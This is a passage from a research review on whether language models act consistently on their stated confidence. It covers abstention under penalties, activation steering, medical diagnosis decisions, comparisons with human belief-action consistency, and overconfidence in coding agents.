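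Results can also reverse from one model to the next. Joshi (2026), in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, returned to the chess variant with hidden royal pieces and scored stated beliefs against a uniform guess over the opponent's pieces. In fresh games with the original set-up, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite again did worse than the uniform guess, by 0.053 on a Brier-type score. With a rebuilt set-up, the next model tested, a Gemini 3.7 model, did slightly better than the uniform guess, by 0.010 to 0.013. In same-day tests, Flash-Lite's deficit was 0.043 smaller with the new set-up than with the old one, so the set-up mattered as well as the model. Joshi scored the accuracy of beliefs, not whether moves followed from them, but a rerun of the Metaculus test would also have to run old and new models through one set-up to attribute a change to the newer models.

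## Do models use their confidence when deciding whether to answer?

Abstaining is the simplest way for a model to act on low confidence, because the model only chooses whether to answer, with no market price or stake involved. The evidence on whether models do this conflicts. In January 2026, researchers at the University of Southern California reported that ten models almost never abstained, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 times the reward for a right one. In March, a group from Google DeepMind and Princeton reported that confidence drives abstention, and that they could make one model abstain more or less by changing its internal signals.

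### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) obtained the January result in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* with a test they call RiskEval. Their prompt told the model that a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost L points, and "ABSTAIN" earned 0. It then asked for the model's best answer and a numerical confidence. Only L changed between runs, from near zero to 100. The prompt never stated the decision threshold, so the model had to work out that it should answer only if its confidence was at least 0.909 when the penalty was 10, or at least 0.990 when it was 100.

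Most of the ten models were small or cheap, including GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2. Wang and colleagues gave them 128 school maths problems from GSM8K, all the graduate science questions in GPQA Diamond, and 128 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which experts wrote to be too hard for current models.

They scored the decisions by policy consistency and by normalised regret, which is the regret divided by 1 + L. For a decision on the wrong side of the threshold, normalised regret equals the distance between the stated confidence and the threshold:

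|c − L/(1 + L)|

For a decision on the right side it is zero.

Suppose a model answers with a stated confidence of 0.80 when the penalty is 10. Its expected score is 0.80 − 0.20 × 10 = −1.2, so by its own estimate it should have abstained. The regret is 1.2 points and the normalised regret is 1.2/11, or 0.109. At a penalty of 100 the same answer has an expected score of −19.2, but the normalised regret rises only to 0.190.

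Abstention rates hardly changed as the penalty rose. Policy consistency was high at penalties of 5 or less, where answering usually fitted the stated confidence anyway, but it dropped sharply at penalties of 10 or more on the two harder benchmarks. The HLE results below are averages over penalties of 10 or more. Wang and colleagues also divided the scores by 1 + L. A model that always abstained would score zero.

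| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE | Policy consistency | Normalised regret | Actual score | Score if it had followed its stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 0.580 | 0.256 | 0.159 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.479 | 0.192 | 0.368 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.907 | 0.841 | 0.148 | 0.059 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 0.499 | 0.403 | 0.084 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
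| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.847 | 0.726 | 0.619 | 0.117 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 0.761 | 0.474 | 0.119 | 0.174 | −0.610 | −0.033 |

GPT-5-mini's decisions matched its stated confidence only about a quarter of the time. Normalised regret makes models that overstate their confidence look better. GPT-4.1-mini was consistent slightly less often than GPT-5-nano but had about a sixth of the regret, simply because its stated confidence of 0.91 was closer to the threshold than GPT-5-nano's 0.51.

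Average stated confidence also stayed flat as the penalty for a wrong answer rose. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues count this as a failure to account for the penalty, but in an appendix they call it desirable. The appendix is right, because the probability that an answer is correct does not depend on the penalty. A higher penalty should change only the decision whether to answer.

### Poor confidence or poor decisions?

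Wang and colleagues conclude that models often "know" their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. The HLE results only weakly support the first half of that claim. ECE on HLE ranged from 0.47 to 0.85 across the ten models. GPT-4.1-mini stated an average confidence of 0.91, but its figures imply that it was right about 7% of the time, assuming it was overconfident at every confidence level. That would mean it had not recognised its own uncertainty.

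The last two columns of the table separate the two faults. GPT-4.1-mini scored −0.853, and following its stated confidence would have raised its score to −0.169. So about 80% of its loss came from answering when its stated confidence was too low to justify it, and the rest came from wrong answers given with confidence above the threshold. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the split was about 40% and 60%. All ten models would still have scored below zero if they had followed their stated confidence, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

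GPQA Diamond is a fairer test of knowing without acting, because four of the models were reasonably well calibrated on it. These figures again cover penalties of 10 and above:

| Model | Average stated confidence | ECE | Policy consistency | Normalised regret | Actual score | Score if it had followed its stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.945 | 0.066 | 0.420 | 0.029 | −0.063 | 0.007 |
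| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 0.826 | 0.070 | 0.160 | 0.139 | −0.107 | 0.002 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.859 | 0.089 | 0.160 | 0.105 | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.675 | 0.089 | 0.005 | 0.284 | −0.274 | 0.000 |

GPT-5-nano showed the clearest gap between stated confidence and behavior. Its average confidence of 0.675 was close to its accuracy. With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, answering at that confidence has an expected score of about −2.6, but the model still answered. Almost none of its decisions matched its stated confidence.

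Gemini 3 Flash's low consistency is weaker evidence that it ignores its stated confidence when deciding whether to answer. A stated confidence of 0.95 justifies answering at a penalty of 10 but not at 100, so whether a decision counts as consistent depends on small differences at the top of the scale, where models tend to give the same few round numbers. Its normalised regret was only 0.029, which suggests that in most of its mismatches the stated confidence was close to the threshold for answering.

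GPT-5-nano lost nothing on GSM8K by acting inconsistently with its stated confidence. Its stated confidence was too low, averaging 0.81 on problems it got right about 97% of the time, so at high penalties the threshold rule required abstaining on nearly all of them. It answered anyway, and its policy consistency was 0.021. The decision to answer was sound, since its normalised score of 0.005 was slightly higher than the 0.002 it would have earned by following its stated confidence.

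### Does confidence determine which questions a model skips?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked whether confidence determines which questions a model abstains on, whatever its overall rate of abstention. They gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and Qwen 80B 1,000 SimpleQA questions, rewritten to have four options each. The experiment, since published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, had four phases:

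1. The model chose one of the four options and could not abstain. The researchers recorded the probability it gave its chosen option, rescaled on separate questions to fit its accuracy. In another call they showed the model its answer and asked for a verbal confidence, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. The same questions came back with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers altered the internal signals of one model, Gemma, while it made the choice from phase 2.
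4. The prompt gave a confidence threshold and told the model to answer only above it. The threshold ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten.

Measuring confidence in phase 1 and abstention later keeps the decision from influencing the confidence it is supposed to explain.

In phase 2, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It was as likely to abstain as to answer when its phase 1 confidence was about 77%, and each further 10 points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Kumaran and colleagues checked whether the pattern could be explained by the question's difficulty, its topic, or how easily a search could retrieve relevant text. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as any of these.

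GPT-4o's confidence influenced which questions it skipped, but the model still left much of the information in that confidence unused. Skipping more than half of the questions raised its accuracy only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Its rescaled confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on the questions used for rescaling. If confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers, keeping only the most confident 43.4% of answers would have given an accuracy of about 94%. Even an AUROC of 0.80 would have allowed about 86%.

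Phase 3 provides causal evidence through activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. The researchers chose 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, and used the difference in average activity between the two sets as the pattern. They then added or subtracted this pattern while Gemma processed 500 new questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of them without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

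This effect is large, but it does not cleanly isolate confidence in an answer. The researchers chose the two sets of questions by the difference between the probabilities of Gemma's best option and the abstain option. The pattern may therefore represent an inclination to abstain as well as uncertainty about the answer. Their follow-up analysis has a similar problem. They attribute 67% of the effect to probability moving between the abstain option and the answer options, and 26% to a change in how confidence maps to choice. But Gemma always picked its most probable option, so moving probability away from the abstain option is almost the same as reducing abstention.

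In phase 4, GPT-4o abstained more as the stated threshold rose, and its phase 1 confidence affected its decisions about as much as the threshold did. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it already abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Under the fitted rule, GPT-4o abstains too readily at every level of confidence, whereas the models in RiskEval abstained too rarely.

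Verbal confidence predicted abstention in phases 2 and 4 in all four models, even after the analysis accounted for the option probabilities. The two measures were only loosely correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4, so the number a model states contains information about its later decision that its option probabilities lack.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but excluded it from the analysis because, like the RiskEval models, it rarely abstained (4% of the time in phase 2). Under the original phase 4 prompt, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. These choices are reasonable for studying how abstention works once it occurs, but they make the study a poor guide to how often models abstain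 when they should.

### Standing by an answer already given

Verbal confidence predicted abstention in that study even though it was worse than the option probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, June 2026) examined this discrepancy. A model first answered a question. In a separate call, it saw its answer and stated its confidence in it. In a third call, it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". Four of the eight model set-ups answered directly (GPT-4o, two Gemma models and Qwen 3 235B), and four reasoned in writing first (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B again). The questions came from benchmarks ranging from SimpleQA to HLE.

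Kumaran computed two AUROCs for each confidence measure, one for how well it predicted the decision to commit or abstain and one for how well it predicted correctness. For stated confidence, the decision AUROC averaged 0.16 higher than the correctness AUROC across 46 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt and confidence format. For confidence taken from the model's token probabilities, the average difference was close to zero.

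Acting on confidence should produce some of this excess. For the agent in the earlier example that escalated every task below 0.80, confidence had an AUROC of about 0.75 for predicting correctness and 1 for predicting its decisions. The resulting excess of about 0.25 is not a fault. A positive difference is therefore evidence that decisions follow stated confidence, at least in rank order.

Kumaran recognised that a threshold on an honest but noisy estimate would create such a difference, and ran a further test on the models that answered directly. He removed from stated confidence whatever the option probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64), but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). If it were extra evidence about the answer, it should have predicted both. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to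 commit to an answer that is separate from the likelihood of being right. The test assumes that option probabilities capture most of the information the model is using, which is plausible for short multiple-choice answers. They are a much weaker proxy for that information in reasoning models, where uncertainty builds up over a long text.

Internal measurements on Gemma 4 31B support the same conclusion. Kumaran trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity just after it had answered, before any prompt had mentioned abstaining. The classifiers predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Steering the model along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often it abstained.

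These results show which answers a model withholds first, but they are weak evidence of whether it withholds enough. In every test, the reasoning models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points. But none of them abstained on more than 46% of any benchmark, and in one of these tests the model got only 7% of the questions right. That model must have given wrong answers to at least 47% of the questions, even though the prompt urged caution.

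Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested 20 models on a similar choice, using 524 questions for each. On five of the battery's six tasks, the model answers and is then asked whether to keep or withdraw the answer, and whether to bet on it. The main measure is the withdrawal rate on wrong answers minus the rate on right ones.

Five models, four of them from Google's Gemini family, kept at least 95% of their answers whether right or wrong. Eight withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones, by an average of 15 points or more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference, at 39.4 points, and GPT-5.4 had a difference of 27.9. DeepSeek R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers on each of the five tasks, although it got every question right on four of them. The other six models fitted none of these patterns.

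The strongest models made so few mistakes that their figures are fragile. Claude Sonnet 4.6's difference reached 93 points on one task, but it got only two of that task's 88 questions wrong. Without that task, its average over the other four would be about 26 points, which is still selective but not exceptional. Gemini 3 Flash got only about 14 of 362 questions wrong on the four tasks scored by simple accuracy, so it was usually right to keep its answers, as it nearly always did. Cacioli ran each model only once.

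The failures that many models shared are more damaging. On six questions designed to mislead, 17 of the 20 models gave a wrong answer every time, kept it and bet on it. The battery does not compare these decisions with a stated probability, so it can't show whether the models failed to detect the error or detected it and failed to act on it.

On the sixth task, the model had to choose whether to answer directly for full credit, take a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both answered directly 98.6% of the time. This was usually the better choice for them, because they scored 0.910 and 0.837 on the task, and answering directly would be better at any confidence above 0.50 even if a hint guaranteed a correct answer. Cacioli takes the result as a sign that these models can judge an answer afterwards but do not adjust beforehand, but the payoffs suggest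 a simpler explanation.

### Naming the right step and not taking it

Models can also be wrong to hold back. In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 2,005 decisions about cancer care, most from clinical guidelines and the rest from published cases of colorectal cancer. For each decision, the models had to recommend a next step, move the patient to a different treatment pathway, or stop and ask for missing information.

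In 3.1% to 9.1% of the items, depending on the model, the written reasoning contained the correct next step but the final decision did not match it. The rates were highest among cautious models (9.1% for Qwen 3.6-Plus, 8.4% for GLM-5 and 8.3% for Minimax M2.7). Often the guideline allowed two or three treatments, and the model listed the right one for the patient but then asked for more information instead of choosing. In other cases it identified the decisive biomarker but still presented several treatments side by side.

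Zhang and colleagues treat these as cases in which a model had the knowledge but failed to decide, which would make them examples of the knowing-doing gap. The count probably overstates how often that happened, because a program flagged an item when the correct step appeared in the reasoning, and a model can list three treatments without working out which one is right. Two oncologists agreed with the program on 93.1% of the verdicts they checked, but they were checking its grading of the final answer, not whether the model had known the answer beforehand. The researchers also did not collect stated confidence, so the results cannot show whether a model held back when its own confidence favoured acting.

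The more decisive models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, made the opposite mistake. They acted when they should have stopped, or chose a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible, on about 21% of the guideline items, compared with 4% to 8% for the other seven models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview chose to stop for more evidence only 4 times, compared with 155 times for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also answered fewer guideline items correctly than its predecessor did, 15.8% compared with 23.0%. Pushing a model to commit more often can reduce unnecessary stopping but increase premature action, which is a worse failure.

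### Why the abstention studies disagree

Much of the conflict arises because the studies measure different things. A model could state confidences spread evenly between 0.50 and 0.90 on 100 questions and abstain on the ten it is least sure of. Its confidence would predict its abstentions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But with a penalty of 10 for wrong answers, it should have abstained on all 100, so its policy consistency would be 10%. By their own measures, Kumaran and colleagues would be right that this model uses its confidence, and Wang and colleagues would be right that it does not.

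The choice of models explains only some of the rest. RiskEval and the four-phase study had no model in common, and the four-phase study dropped the one model that almost never abstained. But Gemini 3 Flash was tested in RiskEval, the commitment study and Cacioli's battery, and its behaviour depended on the task. It had low policy consistency in RiskEval and kept nearly every answer in the battery, yet in the commitment study it abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones on all four benchmarks.

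The prompts differed in how strongly they encouraged abstention. RiskEval asked for the model's "best answer" and mentioned abstaining only as part of the scoring rule. The phase 2 prompt in the four-phase study warned, falsely, that some questions might have no correct option, and added that "It's better to be safe than sorry." The commitment study used a similar warning, and abstention fell when Kumaran removed it. Wording cannot be the whole explanation, since Wang and colleagues saw almost no change when they explicitly told models to abstain if they were not confident enough. But that version of the prompt still asked for a best answer, which conflicted with the instruction to abstain.

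Whether a model decides in one step or two seems to matter less. In phase 2, GPT-4o chose between answering and abstaining in a single reply, and it abstained on more than half of the questions. Five models in Cacioli's battery decided in a separate step and still kept nearly all their answers.

Showing the model its earlier answer probably makes its stated confidence look more closely tied to its decision. In the commitment study, the model saw the same question, answer and any reasoning both when it stated its confidence and when it decided whether to commit. Anything in that text that made the answer look convincing could have raised both its confidence and its chance of committing. In the earlier experiment on city latitudes, merely showing Gemma its own answer raised its confidence and made it less willing to switch. Kumaran's test of the part of stated confidence that option probabilities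 don't explain does not rule this out, because those probabilities came from a prompt that did not display the answer. But confidence and decisions can still be inconsistent when they share a context, as they were in RiskEval, where both appeared in the same reply.

Models may also have trouble converting a penalty into a threshold. GPT-4o responded to thresholds stated outright, while the RiskEval models did not respond to penalties that implied them. Precise arithmetic can't be the only problem, because even a rough estimate shows that a penalty of 100 calls for far more caution than a penalty of 1. To separate the two explanations, a study would have to give one model the same questions with the stakes expressed both ways, and none of these studies did. Smolin and Wilder came closest, and GPT-5.6 Terra did well under either framing, but their thresholds were all at or below one third,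 while RiskEval's failures appear at thresholds above 0.90.

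## Do actions reveal information that the stated probability leaves out?

Most tests so far evaluate a model's choices under stakes that the experimenter sets, such as a penalty for wrong answers or a market price. This works only if the model adopts those stakes. If it acts as though attempting an answer always had some value, it will fail the test even when its stated confidence guides its choices.

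Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, drop this assumption. They ask a model how likely a patient is to have a disease and, in a separate conversation, ask it for a diagnosis. They then test whether any decision maker, whatever it valued, could hold those probabilities and make those diagnoses.

### Two conditions that hold under any preferences

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.30 probability of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 40 patients and clears the other 60. It might diagnose patients at 0.30 because a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, and some of its choices might be random. Neither would help it pick out the patients who are ill, so if these are the only reasons for its choices, about 30% of each group should have the disease, or 12 of the 40 and 18 of the 60.

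If 24 of the 40 and 6 of the 60 had it, the diagnoses would reflect something about the patients that the stated 0.30 left out.

This gives the first condition, sufficiency: once the stated probability is known, the action should say nothing more about the true outcome. Let θ be 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, p the stated probability, and a the action. The condition is

P(a | p, θ) = P(a | p),

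or a ⊥ θ | p for short. The agent described earlier that stated 0.60 on 500 tasks, but kept mostly the ones it would get right, violates it.

The size of a violation is how much knowing the action improves predictions of the outcome. A common measure of prediction error is log loss, the average of −log(probability given to what happened). Predicting 0.30 for all 100 patients has a log loss of 0.611. Predicting 0.60 for the diagnosed patients and 0.10 for the cleared ones reduces it by 24%, to 0.464. The difference, 0.147, is the conditional mutual information between action and outcome, which is zero when the condition holds.

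The second condition, monotonicity, is that as the stated probability rises, choices should shift towards actions that are worth more if the disease is present. With two actions, this means that diagnoses should become more common, or at least no less common. With more actions, let d_a be how much more action a is worth when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy, and let q_a(p) be the share of cases with stated probability p in which the model chooses a. Then

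m(p) = Σ q_a(p) × d_a

must never fall as p rises.

Suppose d is 1 for diagnosing, 0.4 for deferring and 0 for clearing the patient. At p = 0.20 the model diagnoses 10% of patients, defers on 30% and clears 60%, so m, the average of d, is 0.22. At p = 0.60 the shares are 50%, 40% and 10%, and m rises to 0.66. If at p = 0.80 the model diagnosed only 30% and deferred on 60%, m would fall to 0.54.

But the experimenter does not know the values of d, so the model fails only if m falls under every set of unequal values. This model would pass, because m keeps rising if deferring is worth more than diagnosing when the patient is ill, which could be true if deferral led to a specialist. Even a model that diagnosed disease less often as its stated probability rose would pass, because its choices would be consistent with a preference for diagnosing disease in healthy people.

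### What passing and failing can establish

Yamin and colleagues prove that the two conditions together exhaust what these data can reveal. If both hold, one can construct a decision maker that really does believe the stated probabilities and produces exactly the same data:

1. Give it the stated probability p as its belief.
2. Give it preferences for which m never falls, which the second condition guarantees exist.
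3. At each p, have it choose each action as often as the model did.

The first condition ensures that its actions then match the outcomes in the same way as the model's do. The two produce the same combinations of stated probability, action and outcome, so no analysis of those combinations can tell them apart. Other evidence might, such as further prompts about the same patient or measurements of the model's internal activity.

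Passing therefore shows only that the model could hold the belief. Yamin and colleagues give the example of an agent that states a random probability and independently picks a random action. This agent passes without using any belief, because its actions carry no information about the outcome and its choices do not shift the wrong way as the stated probability rises.

A violation of sufficiency can also have more than one explanation. The framework allows random choices and distorted attitudes to risk, but it assumes that preferences depend only on whether the patient has the disease, not on the patient's other characteristics. A model whose preferences led it to diagnose older patients more readily at the same stated probability would violate sufficiency if age also predicted illness.

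Random variation in the belief can also cause a failure. Suppose half of patients have a 0.60 risk of the disease and half have a 0.20 risk. The model states a probability in one conversation and decides whether to diagnose in another. In each conversation, independently, it arrives at the right figure with probability 0.80 and the other figure otherwise, and it diagnoses whenever its figure is 0.60. Among patients for whom it states 0.60, the average risk is 0.58 if it diagnoses the disease in the other conversation and 0.40 if it does not. The action adds information because it reflects a second estimate of the same patient's risk, even though the model always acts on its current estimate.

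This matters in practice because stated probabilities vary. When Yamin and colleagues repeated an identical prompt, the standard deviation of the answers averaged 0.09 for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 0.11 with minimal reasoning. Averaging several stated probabilities for each patient before running the test would reduce the problem.

### Sixteen tests on medical diagnoses

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks. Two tasks used real data, one on structural heart disease from hospital records and one on diabetes from a US health survey. The other two, on fever and on colic in crying infants, used probability models that a paediatrics expert had built. Each task had 200 cases, and the researchers ran each model on every case five times, which gave 1,000 observations per model on each task.

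In one conversation, the model read a short patient description and gave a probability. In another, it read the same description, said whether it could make a decision, and gave the answer it would choose if it had to. The researchers converted these replies into three actions: yes, no and defer. The standard prompt didn't mention any consequences for a mistake, so the "action" was more like a second opinion than a real decision.

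Asking for the diagnosis in a separate conversation prevents the stated probability from influencing it. Experiments on people face the same problem. Rutstrom and Wilcox found in *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs* that asking players for their beliefs changed how they played a repeated game, but only in early rounds and only for players with strongly asymmetric payoffs.

All 16 pairings failed the sufficiency test, with 95% intervals for conditional mutual information that excluded zero. The failures varied greatly in size. In the revised version of the paper, adding the action to the stated probability improved prediction by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The February version ran the comparison in the other direction, measuring how much the true outcome helped to predict the action:

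| Task | GPT-5, high reasoning | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 4.2% | 16.4% | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Colic | 11.5% | 14.8% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Fever | 4.7% | 12.7% | 22.8% | 8.4% |
| Diabetes | 0.2% | 2.8% | −2.4% | 12.3% |

On the diabetes task, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning failed the sufficiency test clearly, but the failure was practically negligible. Its conditional mutual information was 0.019 (interval 0.013 to 0.026), so the test rejects sufficiency, but this is less than 3% of the maximum possible for a yes-or-no outcome. When the prediction also used the patient description, knowing the outcome improved it by 0.00% (interval −0.01% to 0.01%). With 1,000 observations, the test can detect a dependence too small to matter to anyone relying on the stated probability.

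Even the larger gains in the table may be inflated. The model saw only the patient description, never the outcome, so the outcome should not help predict its action once a predictor has fully used the description. Yet adding the outcome to the description still gave significant gains in 12 of the 16 pairings, up to 15.8% for DeepSeek on fever. Yamin and colleagues read this as inconsistency that the context does not explain. More likely, their predictor did not extract everything from the description, or 200 distinct patients were too few to rule out chance associations. Either problem could also have affected the table.

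The two measures of size also disagree sometimes. Llama had the highest conditional mutual information of any pairing on the colic task, at 0.42. With three possible actions, a value that high implies that knowing the outcome should improve prediction of the action by more than a quarter, but the measured gain was 0.6%. This may be partly because the five runs on each patient share an outcome and often share an action, which can look like a general link between outcome and action.

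### Recalibration and the direction of choices

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether correcting the probabilities would remove the dependence. They used isotonic regression, which replaces each stated probability with a value closer to the observed frequency while preserving their order. All 16 pairings still failed, and the estimated dependence rose in 15 of them. For GPT-5 with high reasoning on heart disease, it rose from 0.08 to 0.33.

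Recalibration could hardly have helped, because if a model states 0.30 for two kinds of patient, changing both figures to 0.40 does not distinguish them. Isotonic regression can also merge neighbouring values, so that patients who had received 0.30 and 0.35 both receive 0.33. This discards information from the probability and can leave more for the action to reveal. To make stated probabilities capture what drives the decisions, a developer would need the model to state different probabilities for different kinds of patient.

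The models did better on the second condition. Nine of the 16 pairings met it strictly, meaning that m rose whenever the mix of choices changed, and one violated it. An earlier version of the test compared actions two at a time and found significant reversals in eight pairings. That version is harder to pass because it assumes that offering a third option does not change the relative odds of the other two. In seven of the eight, the reversals occurred only in comparisons that involved deferring. The eighth, Llama on diabetes, also reversed between yes and no, and did so in half of the comparisons. GPT-5 with high reasoning had no significant reversals on any task.

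Llama's stated probabilities were also unusually sensitive to the prompt. The researchers told each model that they would score its probability by squared error, a rule under which the best strategy is to report one's true belief. A model with a stable belief should not change its answer. Llama's answers changed by a root-mean-square average of 0.22 across the four tasks, compared with 0.07 for GPT-5 with high reasoning. This makes it hard to say which of Llama's probabilities its actions should follow.

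A model can also act on its stated probabilities even when they are inconsistent with each other. For example, if a model estimates that half of patients have high blood pressure, and that the risk of disease is 0.60 for those patients and 0.30 for the rest, its estimate of the overall risk should be the weighted average, 0.45. Yamin and colleagues found that the models' estimates typically departed from such averages by much more than those of a statistical model trained on the true probabilities. No model was always the best at this, and the models whose actions best fitted their stated probabilities were not necessarily better at it.

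Smolin and Wilder later addressed noisy readings by inferring one underlying belief from a model's replies to many prompts, instead of treating a single stated probability as the belief. (Wilder also co-wrote the earlier paper.) They found that, for capable models, actions typically contained little information about the outcome beyond this inferred belief. Adding a second hidden quantity to their analysis did not detectably improve their predictions of the models' replies. This suggests that some of the extra information found in actions when tests use a single stated probability comes from imprecise measurement, though the newer study also used different models and cases.

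### How consistently do people act on their stated beliefs?

Economists have run similar tests on people, usually with games in which the best move depends on what the opponent will do. Players state the probability of each move the opponent could make and choose their own move, and the experimenter counts how often that move is the best response to the probabilities they stated. Players are usually not perfectly consistent.

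In *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, Nyarko and Schotter (2002) had 28 students play a two-option game against the same opponent for 60 rounds. They paid the students for accurate predictions of the opponent's choices as well as for their results in the game. For one of the two players, the best move was Green if the probability that the opponent would choose Green was above 0.40, and Red if it was below. Across all players, 1,272 of 1,680 choices (about 76%) were best responses to the player's stated belief, compared with about half if they had chosen at random.

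People best-responded to their stated beliefs less often in games with more options and no repetition. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008), subjects played 14 one-shot games with three options per player and failed to best-respond in almost half of them. Subjects in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* (Rey-Biel, 2009) best-responded more often, in ten games of the same size. *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) compares earlier studies and reports a new experiment in which people tried to pick a different box from an earlier participant.

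| Study | Options per player | Best responses to stated beliefs | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 76% | 50% |
| Rey-Biel | 3 | 67% | 33% |
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 33% |
| Wolff and Folli | 4 | 68% | 25% |

These rates are not comparable with Yamin and colleagues' results, which don't assume particular preferences for the model. Pal and colleagues' betting test is closer because it also fixed the payoffs and let the models take either side of a bet. The highest match rate for a model was 79%, close to the students' 76%, but the GPT models' rates were below 50%. The comparison is still rough because the students played for real money and the models bet an imaginary $100.

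The explanations for human inconsistency are also relevant to interpreting a model's failure. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found that people seemed to view a game differently when stating beliefs than when choosing moves, and that their stated beliefs showed deeper strategic thinking than their moves. Simple carelessness did not explain the mismatch, since a statistical test in their 2004 working paper allowed for noise and still rejected the hypothesis that people's moves were consistent with their stated beliefs.

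Wolff and Folli attribute part of the inconsistency to uncertainty about the belief. They propose that a person has a range of plausible probabilities and draws one each time they answer a question or make a choice that depends on the belief. Someone unsure whether a football team will win might act on a probability of 0.60 now and report 0.33 later without learning anything new. When Wolff and Folli asked people for the same probabilities twice, seven seconds apart, the answers often differed, and people with more uncertain beliefs acted less consistently.

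If something similar happens in language models, a single stated probability should fit their actions least well on the cases where repeated answers vary most. Yamin and colleagues' data include five repetitions per case, which would allow a direct test.

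## Does confidence predict how an agent will fare over a long task?

In a long task, the probability that matters is the agent's chance of completing the whole task successfully, and confidence in single steps is a poor substitute. An agent that is right 95% of the time at each of 20 steps, and can't recover from a mistake, finishes 36% of its tasks, since 0.95²⁰ = 0.36. Real agents often notice mistakes and undo them, so their chances are usually better than multiplying the step probabilities would give.

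For this reason, *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) scores confidence over whole runs, using the last step's confidence, the average across steps or the minimum. If an agent's step confidences are 0.90, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.90, the last is 0.90, the average is 0.78 and the minimum is 0.40. The minimum makes the most sense if one bad step ruins the task, and the last is better if the agent can fix earlier mistakes.

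An agent might take on a task it will fail because it overestimates its chance of success, which is a failure of prediction. It might also estimate a low chance and go ahead anyway, which is an action-belief gap. Most studies of long tasks can detect only failures of prediction, because no decision depends on the estimates they collect.

### Estimates before and after a coding task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. For each task, a separate agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success. Before the work began, this agent could read the task description and the project's code, but could not run or change the code. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). In a variant of the review,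 the researchers prompted it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| Model and actual success rate | Time of estimate | Mean estimate | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 70% | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| | After | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | After looking for bugs | 61% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
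| | After | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| | After looking for bugs | 62% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 64% | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| | After | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | After looking for bugs | 47% | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

Gemini predicted 77% success after seeing its patches, and only 22% of them worked. Its estimates before starting were even worse, averaging 99%.

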